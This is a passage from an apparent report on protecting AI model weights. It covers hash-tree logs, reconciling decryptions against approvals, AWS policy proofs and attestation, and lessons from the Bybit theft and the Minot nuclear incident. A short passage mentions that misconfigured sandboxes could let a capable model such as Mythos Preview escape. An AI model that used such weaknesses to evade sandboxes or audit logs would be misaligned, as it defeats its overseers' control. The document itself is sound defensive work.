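To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the company gives the auditor the entry and three hashes: the one for entry 4, the one covering entries 1 and 2, and the one covering entries 5 to 8. She hashes entry 3 and combines the result with each of the three in turn. If the final hash matches the root she already has, entry 3 was in the log when the company computed that root, and nobody has altered it since. The number of hashes she needs grows slowly with the size of the log, reaching about 20 for a million entries,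 or 640 bytes at the usual length.

The tree also lets her check that nobody has changed earlier entries. Suppose she saved the root when the log had four entries, and it now has eight. The new root should be the hash of her old root combined with the hash covering entries 5 to 8. The company gives her that second hash, and she calculates the root herself. If her result matches the new root, the first four entries have not changed. Logs of other lengths need a few more hashes, but the check works the same way.

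A dishonest company could show one root to its auditor and another to a regulator, so the people who receive roots have to compare them. Log entries are also predictable, so someone with only a hash could work out what an entry contains by trying every likely combination of name, file and time until one matched. Adding a secret random number to each entry before hashing prevents this.

These proofs cover only events that were logged. If a thief copies the weights out of an inference server's memory, the key service makes no entry, and every proof still succeeds. The proofs also can't show that an entry is true. If Google had stored its door records in a hash tree, the tree would have preserved the false record of Ding arriving at work. A log also leaves out people who could have used a route but never did. To find them, a company has to examine the permissions, for instance with automated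 checks like Amazon's.

A counter inside the HSM helps reveal missing log entries for one key. The module adds one to the counter each time it uses the key, and nobody can turn the counter back. If the counter has advanced by 40 in a month and the log has 39 entries for that month, one entry is missing.

### Forty decryptions and thirty-seven approvals

A checker can find out whether the uses in a log were legitimate by comparing the log with a record that someone else keeps. For example, the key service might log 40 decryptions of a model's weights in a month when the approval system logs 37 approvals.

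The checker has to pair the records one by one, because subtracting one total from the other can undercount the decryptions without approval. If engineers never used two of the approvals, 35 decryptions have one and five don't, but the totals still differ by only three. For each decryption, she looks for an approval with the same requester and file, given beforehand and still in force at the time. She counts each approval only once.

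In this example all 37 approvals find a partner, which leaves three decryptions.

| Caller in the key log | What the checker finds | What remains to be done |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency account, Sunday, 3.12 a.m. | An incident report from the same night, and an on-call engineer who confirms that she used the account to restart a failed service | Ask who reviewed the use afterwards, and whether the company changed the account's password |
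| Backup job | A scheduled program that decrypts the weights and encrypts them again under a different key | Find the backup, its key and that key's log |
| Unknown caller | A service account with no listed owner, on a machine that no longer exists | Treat it as a theft until someone proves otherwise |

The emergency use is the easiest to accept, if the incident report relies on more than a statement from the engineer who used the account.

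The harmless-looking backup job may be the most useful discovery because it shows that another copy of the weights exists under another key, which the 40 entries don't cover. If the backup wasn't in the company's inventory, the checker has found a new access point and has to repeat the exercise there.

The first step is to disable the unknown caller's account and preserve every log that mentions it. The checker then searches earlier months for the same caller, looks at how much data left the network after the decryption, and asks who created the account. The company may find an innocent explanation, such as a forgotten experiment. If it doesn't, it is in the same position as Microsoft, which knew that something had gone wrong but couldn't determine how.

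How often a company should compare the records depends on its egress limit. At 10 megabits a second, a thief needs 19 days to send out the 2-terabyte model, or five if he compresses it. If the unknown caller appeared on the 3rd and the checker compared the records on the 30th, the thief would have had 27 days. Even a weekly comparison could come too late to stop the compressed copy. Software can match the records every night and leave people to investigate the exceptions.

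Unused approvals also need review. An engineer who never used her permission may have changed her mind, or she may have reached the weights without going through the key service. The count of decryptions can also understate how often someone opened the file, because in many systems the key service unlocks a second key, which a program can then use repeatedly without contacting the service again. The storage system's record of reads helps with both problems.

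The Board describes a version of this comparison that Google runs on login tokens. When Google issues a token, it gives the token a unique identifier and records it in a database. A forged token has no entry there, so Google's servers can reject it. Microsoft's servers checked only the signature, which the stolen key made valid. A key service could likewise require an approval number for every decryption and look it up before acting. It would then have refused all three leftover requests, including the engineer's at 3.12 on Sunday morning. A company that wants to allow such requests will make exceptions for emergencies and backups, and it should reconcile those most carefully.

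### Recording what administrators do

A key log might show that an administrator decrypted checkpoint 40 at 2.02 p.m. with a valid approval to run an evaluation, but not whether she then ran the evaluation or copied the file. A recording of her session would show which she did. Session recordings are most useful for monitoring administrators, who can do too many things once logged in for a single approval to describe. They might also expose someone using an engineer's stolen token, who would look like the engineer in the log but might search for documents the engineer had no reason to want.

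Hardly anyone has time to watch the recordings. If 20 administrators each spend two hours a day on sensitive systems, they produce 40 hours of recordings a day, enough to occupy five people full time. It makes more sense to store the recordings and watch only those that match an unexplained decryption, plus a few chosen at random so that nobody can predict which. Recordings also miss the backup job and anything else that runs without a screen.

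Screen recording intrudes considerably on privacy. It can capture a message from a spouse, news of a colleague's medical leave or a complaint about a manager, all unrelated to the weights. Managers could also use the recordings to judge how fast people work. Staff who expect that have a reason to avoid the recorded systems, perhaps by copying the weights somewhere that isn't recorded. The recordings are also a security risk, since they may show passwords and the layout of the systems that guard the weights.

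A company can reduce these drawbacks by recording only sessions on machines that can reach the weights or their keys, and by telling staff when recording is on. Capturing typed commands as text, with passwords masked, exposes much less than video does. The company could also require two people to approve each viewing, and log it where the administrators themselves can see it. Keeping recordings as long as a key log would be excessive, so a company might delete them after 90 days unless an investigation needs them, while keeping the key log for years. It would then have to identify the unknown caller within those 90 days to see what he did.

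## Amazon's automated checks on storage policies and servers

In a large company, so many permissions overlap that nobody can work out by hand who could open the weights. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business and one of the hosts of Claude, built a tool called Zelkova that works this out by mathematical proof. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) describes the tool.

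### From a policy to a formula

An access policy on AWS is a list of statements. Each statement allows or denies certain users certain actions on certain files, and may add conditions, such as the network a request must come from. AWS refuses a request unless it matches at least one "allow" statement and no "deny" statement.

These rules are simple, but their combined effect can be hard to see. In one of the paper's examples, a university policy lets everyone read a course's files but blocks students from reading the exam answers. "Everyone" includes people outside the university, so a stranger can read the answers.

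Some companies search their policies for warning signs such as a wildcard, an asterisk that stands for any text. A text search can't tell a dangerous wildcard from one that another statement makes harmless, and it misses mistakes that involve no wildcard. Backes and colleagues give two policies for a message queue that differ only in a prefix on one condition. Without the prefix, every message must come from a named source. The prefix limits the condition to requests that state a source, so anyone can send messages by leaving the source blank.

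Zelkova translates a policy into a formula *A*, which is true for exactly the requests that the policy allows:

*A* = (some "allow" statement matches) AND NOT (some "deny" statement matches)

The company writes its intended rule as another formula, *P*, which is true for every request it is willing to allow. A solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, then looks for a request that satisfies *A* but not *P*. Any such request breaks the rule. If none exists, the rule holds for every request the formulas can describe.

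### A store of weights with a forgotten wildcard

Suppose a company keeps its weights in a store on AWS. Its rule is that only the inference role, an identity the inference servers take on, may read files with names ending in ".weights", and only from a network called "cluster". The store's policy has two statements, one of them left over from when a researcher shared some settings files with a university.

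| Purpose of the statement | Who may read | Which files | From where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the model | The inference role | All | The cluster network |
| Sharing settings | Anyone | Any name that matches \*config\* | Anywhere |

For a user *u* on a network *n* who wants to read a file *f*, the two formulas are:

*A* = (*u* = inference AND *n* = cluster) OR (*f* contains "config")

*P* = (*u* = inference AND *n* = cluster) OR (*f* doesn't end in ".weights")

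The last part of *P* stops the solver from reporting reads of files that the rule doesn't cover.

A request breaks *P* only if the file ends in ".weights" and the user or the network is the wrong one. The statement for running the model never allows such a request, so the solver has to use the statement for sharing settings. It needs a file name that contains "config" and ends in ".weights", and it can construct one:

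- User: a stranger
- Network: the public internet
- File: config.weights

The file doesn't have to exist yet. An engineer who saves a training run in a folder called "new-config" would make its weights public without changing the policy.

The company might first add a statement that denies every request from outside the cluster network. The solver would then find another breach, in which an intern on the cluster network reads config.weights. If the company deletes the settings statement instead, *A* shrinks to "*u* = inference AND *n* = cluster", which is also the first half of *P*. No request can then satisfy *A* and break *P*, so the rule holds for every user, network and file name, including any created later.

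A person checking by hand would probably take a sample of accounts and try to open the weights with each. Suppose she tries to open checkpoint-40.weights from 1,000 outside accounts while the settings statement is still in force. AWS correctly refuses every attempt, and she concludes that the store is closed to outsiders. Testing more accounts wouldn't reveal the flaw, because it depends on the name of the file.

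Sampling also works badly when the flaw does depend on the account. If 3 of a company's 5,000 accounts can wrongly read the weights, a random sample of 50 will miss all three about 97% of the time. Trying every possible request is impossible. *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies* (Backes, Berrueco and colleagues) counts 10¹² possible AWS account numbers and 2¹²⁸ possible IPv6 addresses. At a million attempts a second, the account numbers would take about 12 days and the addresses about 10²⁵ years.

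The solver is fast because it rules out whole classes of requests at once, as in the config.weights example. In the 2018 paper, Zelkova answered 99% of questions within 160 milliseconds, and Amazon ran it millions of times a day. Names with several wildcards can be much harder, and standard solvers sometimes never finish on them. Amazon wrote an extra solver for those cases and runs three solvers at the same time, using the first answer. If all three run out of time, or the policy contains something Zelkova can't translate, the result is "unknown", which a checker should count as a failure until someone has investigated.

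In 2018, Zelkova didn't yet show users the offending request, a feature the paper lists as future work. An engineer whose policy failed would have had to find the forgotten wildcard herself.

### Asking who has access

Writing *P* requires someone to know what to worry about. AWS supplies a ready-made rule for the most common worry, that a store is open to the public. *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control* (2024) explains the definition behind the rule, which starts from the idea that a policy should name only a small number of trusted accounts, networks or users and treats any access beyond them as public. The rule would catch the settings statement, but presumably not a policy that let all of a company's own employees read the weights.

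In December 2019 AWS launched IAM Access Analyzer, which uses Zelkova to list who has access, so the customer doesn't have to write a rule first. Backes and colleagues explain the method with a policy that:

- allows requests from networks *a* and *b*,
- allows requests from organisation 2, whatever the network,
- denies requests from network *b* unless they come from organisation 1.

The software begins with the broadest description, "any request", and uses Zelkova to check whether the policy allows anything that the narrower descriptions would not cover. If not, it moves to the narrower descriptions and repeats the check. It ends with three findings: anyone on network *a* has access, organisation 2 has access, and organisation 1 has access from network *b*.

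The finding about organisation 2 is slightly too broad, because the policy refuses organisation 2 on network *b*. Findings can overstate access in this way, but together they never omit access that the policy grants. A checker should prefer overstated access to omitted access. She can read the three findings and decide whether the company intended each one, which is much easier than working out how the policy's statements interact.

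The original service looked for access from outside the customer's account or organisation. In June 2025 AWS added an analysis of insiders, which combines all the relevant policies and lists the roles and users that can reach a chosen store. Security teams had previously done this by hand or with tools that searched for patterns. For the company that claimed to have twelve readers, the analysis would do much of the tracing from the store back to those with access, but the checker would still have to find out which people can take on each role. The launch announcement mentions file stores, one type of database and the snapshots of another, but not decryption keys or the disks of running servers.

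### Thirty minutes, a day or a year

Engineers often change permissions, so a correct answer about who has access can soon be out of date. AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work* lists the service's delays, which the table compares with a yearly review.

| Check | Longest normal wait before a bad change appears |
|---|---|
| Proof that the company runs before it applies the change | None |
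| Outside access, after a change to the store's own policy | 30 minutes |
| Outside access, after a change to an organisation-wide limit on resources | 24 hours |
| Insider access | About a day |
| Yearly review | A year |

A yearly review can also miss a mistake altogether. If an engineer opens a data store to the public and closes it three days later, a review on one random day of the year has less than a 1% chance of catching it.

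At 10 gigabits a second, a stranger could copy a 2-terabyte model from a public store in 27 minutes, so a thirty-minute delay could be too long. The company's own egress limit may not slow the copying, because someone who reads the store directly may never pass through it. For weights, the most important check is therefore the one before the change takes effect.

Since November 2023, AWS has offered automated checks that can detect when a new version of a policy is more permissive than the old one. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer introduces custom policy checks powered by automated reasoning* (2023) suggests approving policies automatically if they pass, which gives people more time to study the rest. However, a policy that was already public passes this comparison if the new version is no more permissive. AWS also publishes sample reference policies, which a company can use as a fixed standard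 for checking every new version.

### A proof of the wrong rule

The solver checks only the rule it receives, which may not cover everything the company meant to protect. Suppose the company with the ".weights" rule later lets all staff read every other file in the store so that they can share data. If the training team then starts saving checkpoints with names ending in ".ckpt", all staff can read them. The proof still succeeds every night because the rule identifies weights by file name. To catch this, someone has to compare the rule with an inventory of what the store contains.

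The insider analysis covers only the resources that the customer selects, so it can miss copies of the weights kept elsewhere. A customer can select every supported type of resource in every account, and the service will then pick up new ones as they appear, but it still won't find a research copy on a server's disk or with another cloud company. The insider analysis also can't produce findings for organisations with more than 70,000 users and roles, and the analysis of outside access doesn't currently report access by AWS's own services.

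Customers can also let someone else control access to a store by accepting requests through an access point in another customer's account. Access Analyzer doesn't examine the policy on that access point. According to AWS's *Reviewing bucket access using IAM Access Analyzer for S3*, the service lists such a store as public or as shared with other accounts, depending on its settings. A checker can see from the listing that someone else controls access, but has to ask them who has it.

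An administrator can make a finding less visible by archiving it, which marks the access as intended. He can also define "outside" as outside the whole organisation, so that a store open to every account within it produces no finding about outside access. People who can read the weights therefore shouldn't control these settings. A checker can test the setup by opening a decoy store to an outside account and seeing whether a finding appears within 30 minutes and whether anyone asks her about it.

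A mistake in Zelkova's translation of the policy language would also make its proofs unreliable. A second translator would help, because if the two tools disagreed about a policy, at least one of them would be wrong. *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification* (Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov, 2023) describes one that the software company Stedi built to prove that its staff's accounts can't reach customer data. But both translators rely on Z3, a solver from Microsoft, so a fault in Z3 could make both tools give wrong results.

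### Connections that should fail

A policy proof examines a system's settings, but the system can behave differently from them. Invariant tests, which check conditions that should always hold, are meant to catch some of those differences. In an example Anthropic gave in April 2026, two machines shouldn't be able to send each other network traffic, and a test checks that they can't. Anthropic says it runs such tests on new infrastructure code and that they make both mistakes and malice easier to notice. It doesn't say which rules have a test or what happens when a test fails.

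A company could extend this to the live network. Every hour, a program on one machine would try to reach another that should be unreachable, and raise an alarm if it got an answer. That would catch changes that an administrator made by hand rather than through code. A network of 1,000 machines has 999,000 pairs of sender and receiver, which is a lot to test every hour, but dividing the machines into ten segments leaves only 90 pairs of segments to test. Testing by segment could miss a single badly configured machine, so the program should use different machines each time.

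A test program that has crashed raises no alarms either, so test programs should also try a connection that ought to work and report if that one fails.

Anthropic has a reason to run such tests. It says in the same document that its sandboxes, the closed environments where it runs a model's actions during training and evaluation, may sometimes be misconfigured in ways that would let a model as capable as Mythos Preview escape. It increasingly uses Mythos Preview to look for these weaknesses.

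### Servers without an administrator login

None of these checks covers a technician at the cloud company who can reach the machine that runs the model. The dispute between Habryka and Karnofsky over Anthropic's hosts centred on such technicians. Amazon's answer is Nitro, the special hardware and software under the servers it has rented out since 2018.

Amazon's Nitro servers have no administrator login, which on an ordinary server would let an administrator do anything. Staff maintain them by sending commands from a fixed list, none of which can read a customer's data. AWSInsider (2024) quotes the company as saying that the design also covers servers with GPUs and other AI chips, and that the operator "must have no ability" to reach customers' model weights.

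AWS hired NCC Group, a British security consultancy, to review the design in late 2022 and early 2023. Redford and Kuan (2023), in *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System*, examined seven claims from AWS and upheld all of them. The claims include:

- No employee can log in to the underlying server.
- No administrative command can reach customer content on it.
- AWS always logs the use of these commands.
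- The servers run only tested and signed software, and no employee can install code on them directly.

The reviewers found no "break glass" procedure in the design, meaning staff have no special account for getting into a Nitro server to fix it when something goes wrong. AWS accepted this because it already has to cope with servers that fail. A malicious operator could do about as much harm as a small hardware failure, and quotas limit how many machines the operator could affect in a given period.

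AWS vice president Liguori announced the result in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, writing that no AWS operator can circumvent the controls. The reviewers' claim is narrower. They interviewed several experienced Nitro engineers, read design documents and watched demonstrations by screen sharing. They did not test the system hands-on or closely examine how AWS built particular components, and they say they can't confirm that the real system matches its design. In auditors' terms, this was a design check, and much of the evidence came from asking people, the kind of evidence the PCAOB ranks lowest.

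The review also excluded the parts that matter most for Habryka's argument. It didn't assess physical security, the Nitro cards and their software, or the hypervisor, which separates customers who share a machine. Habryka imagined a team with physical access and a senior executive's support. Redford and Kuan give no assurance about a physical attacker or about later policy changes, whether AWS makes them voluntarily or because someone forces it to. Their report makes it less likely that an ordinary Amazon technician can read the weights on her own initiative, but Habryka's scenario remains about as plausible as before.

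One of the seven claims covers data on disk only if the disk is encrypted. AWS still lets customers use unencrypted volumes, so the claim would not cover a checkpoint that a developer left on one.

### Releasing a key only to approved software

Nitro keeps out Amazon's administrators, but not the customer's. The forty engineers in the earlier example could still read the weights by changing the code on the inference servers. Attestation can reduce the number of engineers who can do this.

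AWS (2025) began offering attestation for its ordinary rented servers in September 2025. Customers could already set up a server that gave their own staff no access, but they had no way to verify that a particular server was set up like that. With attestation, the release of a decryption key works roughly as follows:

1. The company builds a server image, a file that contains everything the server will run, and computes a measurement, which is a hash of the contents.
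2. It writes that measurement into the policy on the key that protects the weights.
3. When a server starts from the image, Amazon's hardware measures the software.
4. The inference program requests decryption and attaches a signed document with the measurement.
5. The key service compares the two measurements. AWS says it allows the request only if they match.

If one of the forty engineers adds a line of code to copy the weights elsewhere, the image's measurement changes and the key service rejects the request for the key. The engineer would then need someone to add the new measurement to the key's policy, so the people to monitor are those who can edit that policy. Each edit could require two-party control. Most companies change their inference software often, so the approvers would have to review the changes in each version. Otherwise, attestation would only confirm that the servers run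 whatever the engineers wrote.

An outside examiner could use the same mechanism. AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance attestation* says that a customer can prove to a third party that the customer's own administrators cannot access a server. A developer could thus give an auditor better evidence than a configuration file, because the evidence would come from the hardware and not from the developer's staff.

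The measurement describes the software at the moment the server started. According to AWS's *Attestable AMIs*, a later change to the software affects the measurement only after a restart, and only if the change survives the restart. An attacker who takes over a running program may therefore leave no sign in the measurement. If a server has been running for 90 days, its measurement is 90 days old, which is a good reason to restart servers often. Attestation also doesn't show that the approved software is safe. A server still passes the check if its approved image includes a remote login that somebody forgot to remove.

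### Confidential inference and its proofs

At Amazon's conference in late 2025, two of its engineers used a language model to demonstrate confidential inference, which hides a model from the owner of the machine. *AWS re:Invent 2025*, a third party's summary of the talk, describes how they packaged the model's software as an image and tied the decryption key to the image's measurement. Another *AWS re:Invent 2025* summary reports that attestation now covers servers with GPUs and AI accelerators. Large models need those chips, but Amazon's older isolated environments, called enclaves, didn't support them. The demonstration doesn't show that any developer protects a frontier model this way.

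Experts in the field would like to see more formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check security properties. Gekker and colleagues ranked it ninth in importance, behind confidential computing for weights and other sensitive components (fourth) and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights (eighth). Their paper discloses that one author co-founded a company that could profit from the recommendation on formal verification.

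Amazon has since applied formal verification to part of Nitro. *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* (Saidi) describes a small hypervisor component that controls all access to the memory of customers' virtual machines. It launched in 2026, according to AWS (2026). Amazon's engineers proved that unauthorised parties can't read or change a virtual machine's private data during any sequence of events that the proof covers.

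This partly fills a gap in the NCC Group review, which didn't assess the hypervisor. The proof covers the commands that start, run and shut down a virtual machine, and Amazon plans to extend it to other parts. It assumes that the hardware and the compiler, which turns the engineers' code into instructions for the chip, both work correctly. The component is available on servers with Graviton5, Amazon's own general-purpose processor. Saidi doesn't say whether it is available on any servers with AI accelerators, which are the ones most likely to hold a frontier model's weights.

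Attestation and the proof both ultimately depend on the chip maker. If someone extracts the secret a chip uses to sign its statements, they can sign false ones, and the key service will release the key to a machine running any software they choose. Researchers have found serious weaknesses in attestation hardware from more than one manufacturer. Chip makers are also reluctant to promise protection against physical attack, which matters here because the owner of a data centre has full physical access to the chips.

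Amazon owns the Nitro machines and also designed the hardware that signs the statement. That is acceptable for a developer worried about a careless or corrupt technician, because the technician can't alter the chip's design. But a developer worried about Amazon itself would be relying on Amazon's hardware for evidence of Amazon's conduct. Saidi says that Amazon plans to let third parties inspect the Isolation Engine's source code and proofs. They could then check the reasoning without trusting Amazon, but would still need a way to confirm that the machines in the data centre run the code they inspected.

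## The Bybit theft, where several approvers saw the same false screen

A key service can use attestation to check which software is requesting a key, but a person who approves a request usually has only what a screen shows her. On 21 February 2025, hackers used an altered web page to steal about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai. The transfer needed signatures from at least three people, and the hackers got them all from the authorized signers. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea in *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025).

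### A routine transfer

Bybit kept much of its ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, in a cold wallet, kept offline for safety. Staff regularly moved some to a warm wallet, which is connected to the internet and so easier to reach. The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* explains that each of these transfers needed signatures from several employees, who used a platform from a supplier called Safe. Each signer read the details on Safe's web page and then signed with a secret key.

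Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive, was at home in Singapore that evening. He and two other executives had to sign, according to the Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a syndicated New York Times report. Zhou signed last. By his account in CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, the web address was Safe's and the page showed the correct destination. He didn't check the data on his hardware signing device before signing. Thirty minutes later his chief financial officer called to say all the ether was gone.

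The page came from Safe, but the hackers had changed it. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025) explain in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* that the page worked normally until Bybit was about to send money from this wallet. It then showed the planned transfer but sent the signing devices a different instruction, which gave the hackers control of the wallet. The three work for NCC Group, the consultancy that reviewed Amazon's Nitro design.

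Bybit hired two security firms, Sygnia and Verichains, to investigate. Sygnia traced the theft to malicious code from Safe's infrastructure and found no compromise of Bybit's infrastructure, according to DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds*. American Banker reported that Safe at first said it had found no evidence that its official web page was compromised. Safe later confirmed that the hackers got in through a developer's computer.

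By August 2026, Bybit had recovered about $48.4 million, and exchanges and other firms had frozen another $30.5 million (Bybit, 2026). Together that is about 5% of the loss. Even this was possible only because Ethereum's public ledger records where the money goes.

### Why a fourth signature would not have helped

A quorum rule like ICANN's assumes that a thief has to win over the card holders one at a time. Bybit's signers also had separate keys, but the hackers changed the one page that all of them read, without stealing a key or bribing a signer. Any additional signers would have seen the same routine transfer on that page.

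More signers would have meant more hardware devices, each adding a small chance that somebody noticed the substitution. Zhou said in a live broadcast that for this kind of transfer the device "shows a lot of code" and not the destination. Rivas and colleagues compared how a genuine and an altered request would look and found them easy to confuse. One setting differed from a normal ether transfer, but Bybit had used it for a legitimate transfer in January, so a signer who noticed it might still have approved.

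Giving each signer a separate screen isn't always enough either. In an earlier $50 million theft from Radiant Capital, another crypto business, hackers compromised the developers' laptops. According to The Block, the laptops showed a familiar Safe page while the devices signed something else. A checker therefore has to establish what one attacker could reach, as well as which page everyone reads.

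She can start by asking each approver how he knows what he is approving and where that information came from. Two approvers may work in different offices on different laptops but depend on the same ticket server, and whoever controls that server can deceive them both.

Comparing a key log with the approvals, as in the example of the forty decryptions, would not have exposed the Bybit theft, because the right people had given valid signatures before the wallet acted.

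### Who is asking, what is asked and what will run

An approver may confirm who is making a request, what the request is for, or what the system will execute. Bybit's signers checked the requester and the purpose but assumed that the system would execute what was requested.

| What an approver may confirm | At Bybit | In a request for weights |
|---|---|---|
| Who is asking | Colleagues, for a transfer the company had planned | A colleague who logged in with her own security key |
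| What is asked | A transfer between two of the company's wallets | "Copy checkpoint 40 to the evaluation cluster" |
| What will be executed | A change of control over the cold wallet | A command, and every script and setting it depends on |

Two employees who read the same ticket in the same tool confirm only its text, and the command that will run is often stored elsewhere. Suppose the ticket starts a script that copies the checkpoint to the destination listed in a settings file. After both employees approve, someone who can edit that file replaces the evaluation cluster with a storage account outside the company. The script then sends the weights to the thief, even though both employees approved an honest request from a real colleague.

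Showing the approvers the command helps only if they can tell what it does. A command like "Run copy-job" is hardly more informative than the ticket. Bybit's signers had a similar problem, because the instruction on their devices called another program, and the standard format for displaying such requests can't readably show what that program will do.

For weights, a company can tie the approval to a single hash of the command, script and settings. The server that runs the job recomputes the hash just before starting and refuses to run the job if anything has changed. Safe added a related check after the theft, and Rivas and colleagues confirmed that its server no longer accepts a proposed transfer whose details don't match the signature.

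The hash would stop the change to the settings file, but it wouldn't protect approvers whose screen was false from the beginning, because they would approve the hash of the wrong command.

### Remedies and their costs

Check Point Research's *The Bybit Incident* calls for people to validate each transaction through several independent channels. Blockworks' *Profiting from disaster* describes an influx of security firms, each claiming that its own technology could have prevented the theft. Trail of Bits also sells the service it recommends in *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025), and it says that some of its points about Bybit's practices are inferred from outside and may be wrong. Its remedies are still sensible, and most of them would carry over to model weights, though with trade-offs.

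Trail of Bits recommends that signers run an independent program on a separate, secure workstation and compare the hash it produces, byte by byte, with the one on their signing device. Verisign's representative does much the same at ICANN's ceremony. An AI developer could buy a second approval screen from another supplier. The second screen would have to take the request directly from the server that will run the command, because if it took the request from the first tool, it would repeat any false information from that tool.

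The company would then have two suppliers to pay and two systems to secure, and every approval would take longer. Comparing the hashes is also tedious. A typical hash has 64 characters, and a busy person may check only the first and last four. A thief could find a false request that matches those eight in about four billion attempts, which an ordinary computer can make within an hour. People who might compare all 64 characters twice a month probably wouldn't do it thirty times a week.

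An approver's own signing device can summarize the data it is about to sign, without relying on the web page. Rivas and colleagues say that this can protect the approver even if a hacker fully controls her laptop. The software engineer Jameson Lopp is more pessimistic about complex transactions, because the device lacks the information needed to work out their outcome.

Rivas and colleagues suggest making the transactions simpler. Bybit needed only two kinds of transfer from this wallet, so a wallet limited to those two could have described each one in words. A developer's device might likewise sign only a few kinds of action, such as "copy checkpoint 40 to the evaluation cluster for four hours". Engineers would lose flexibility, since every new kind of job would need new software on the device. They would soon ask for an "other" option, and approvers who used it would have to read code again.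 If everyone has the same model of device, a fault in it could also mislead everyone, but supporting two models roughly doubles the work.

Trail of Bits suggests locking funds for a time before they move, or restricting where they can go. A delay on rare, large transfers would help expose a theft only if someone used the time to examine the pending instruction by another route. Bybit learned of the theft within thirty minutes because the ether had left. During a one-day delay, no ether would have left to alert anyone.

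A delay that applied only to large sums would not have prevented this theft, because the instruction that the executives signed moved no ether. It changed who controlled the wallet, which the hackers then emptied. For weights, a delay should therefore also cover changes to the list of approvers, the permitted destinations and the policy on the decryption key.

The burden of a 24-hour delay depends on how often it applies. If it applied to all thirty weekly requests in the earlier example, engineers would spend 720 hours a week waiting and would look for a way round the rule. Two transfers a month to new destinations would add only two days of waiting. Emergencies are harder, because a company whose data centre has failed may need to run its model elsewhere at once. The company can approve a standby site in advance, but it then has to guard another copy of the model there.

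An automated check could make the delay more useful. Rivas and colleagues think an internal service that compared each transaction with fixed policies might have prevented the theft. Such a service reads the instruction itself, so a false web page can't affect the check. But somebody has to write the policies and keep them current, and a policy that left out changes of control would have let this instruction through.

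### What Bybit and Safe changed

Within a month of the theft, according to Bybit's *The Billion-Dollar Heist and What It Means for Crypto Security* (2025), the exchange completed nine security audits and introduced more than 50 new measures. Security experts now supervise each authorisation from start to finish. Bybit also made more use of hardware security modules and of multi-party computation, in which several parties sign together without anyone assembling the whole key.

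Those last two measures protect keys, and the hackers never had the signers' keys. A hardware module would have signed the false instruction just as the executives' devices did. The supervision is more relevant if the experts don't read the same page as the signers. Bybit didn't explain in its announcement what the experts look at.

In a statement published by the Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025), a non-operating body that promotes Safe's products, the team that runs the wallet said it had rebuilt all its infrastructure and replaced every credential. It also promised to lead an industry effort to make transactions easier to verify. The rebuilding should have removed this intruder, but it doesn't protect a signer who relies on the page alone if another intruder gets in. The head of Squads, a rival supplier with a commercial interest in the claim, said in Blockworks' *Solana multisig provider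 conducting 'comprehensive review' after Safe exploit* that sophisticated hackers can "potentially compromise any frontend", and Safe's experience supports him.

### Did the approval scheme work?

Bybit says that it followed the industry's best practice and that an outside supplier was at fault. Safe's team says that outside researchers found no vulnerability in its source code or in the programs that control the wallets. Both statements can be true. The wallet worked as designed when it received the required number of signatures and carried out the instruction.

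Hasu, a pseudonymous investor in Safe, thought that blaming the supplier was the wrong lesson to draw. ChainCatcher's *Hasu defends Safe amidst controversy* quotes him as saying that anyone moving over $1 billion has no reason not to verify the message on a second, offline machine. The founder of the trading firm Wintermute called his remarks misleading. Hasu had a financial interest in defending Safe, but Zhou has conceded part of Hasu's point, telling the New York Times, "I should have paid more attention on this area."

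Bybit's approval process would have passed an auditor's test of operation, because the required people signed before the wallet acted, but it should have failed a test of design. Bybit required several signatures so that no single compromise could empty the wallet, yet one altered page was enough to empty it. A supplier's page is part of the approval scheme if the approvers have no other way to see what they are signing. The same is true of an AI developer's ticketing tool, whether the developer built it or bought it.

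A checker can test whether a false screen would fool the approvers. With the company's permission, she changes a test copy of the approval tool so that it shows the evaluation cluster as the destination but sends the server a different one. She then requests a decoy file and lets the usual approvers handle the request without warning them. A person or an automated check should refuse the request before the file moves. If the decoy arrives at the wrong address, adding another approver who uses the same tool won't fix the problem.

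## Checkers who share habits, at an air base and in hospitals

In August 2007, a US Air Force bomber flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Louisiana with six nuclear warheads under its wing, and its pilots didn't know they were carrying them. Unlike the signers at Bybit, who were all deceived by the same altered web page, the crews who had to check the load of cruise missiles at Minot weren't deceived by anyone, and each crew could have looked at the missiles directly.

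### Six warheads on the wrong pylon

The Air Force was moving cruise missiles from Minot to Barksdale Air Force Base. Staff at Minot removed the nuclear warheads, and B-52 bombers flew some of the missiles south on two pylons, which are racks that hold six missiles under each wing. The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), by a panel that advises the US defence secretary, explains how a pylon of missiles with their warheads still inside got onto the flight of 30 August. Staff had replaced one of the two scheduled pylons with another whose parts were closer to their expiry dates. They recorded the swap in the movement plan but not in the documents crews used each day. Those documents still listed the original pylon, and nobody had removed its warheads.

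A missile looks the same from outside with or without a warhead, so the procedure required people to check the payload at each handover. Senator Carl Levin read a list of the missed checks at a hearing in February 2008, and an Air Force general called it "pretty accurate". The table combines Levin's list, from the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008), with the Defense Science Board's account and a detail about the aircrew from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*.

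| Who | What the procedure required | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout crew, which opens the storage building | Verify every missile in the building before any other work starts | Didn't verify them properly |
| Convoy crew, which tows the pylon to the aircraft | Verify the payload | Skipped it |
| Munitions scheduling office | Verify the pylon's status before permitting the move | Gave permission without verifying |
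| Crew chief at the aircraft | Verify the payload before accepting the load | Accepted it without verifying |
| Aircrew | Check every missile on both pylons | Checked only the pylon with the harmless missiles |
| Aircraft commander | Confirm that the crew had checked each missile, and note it in the log | Did neither |

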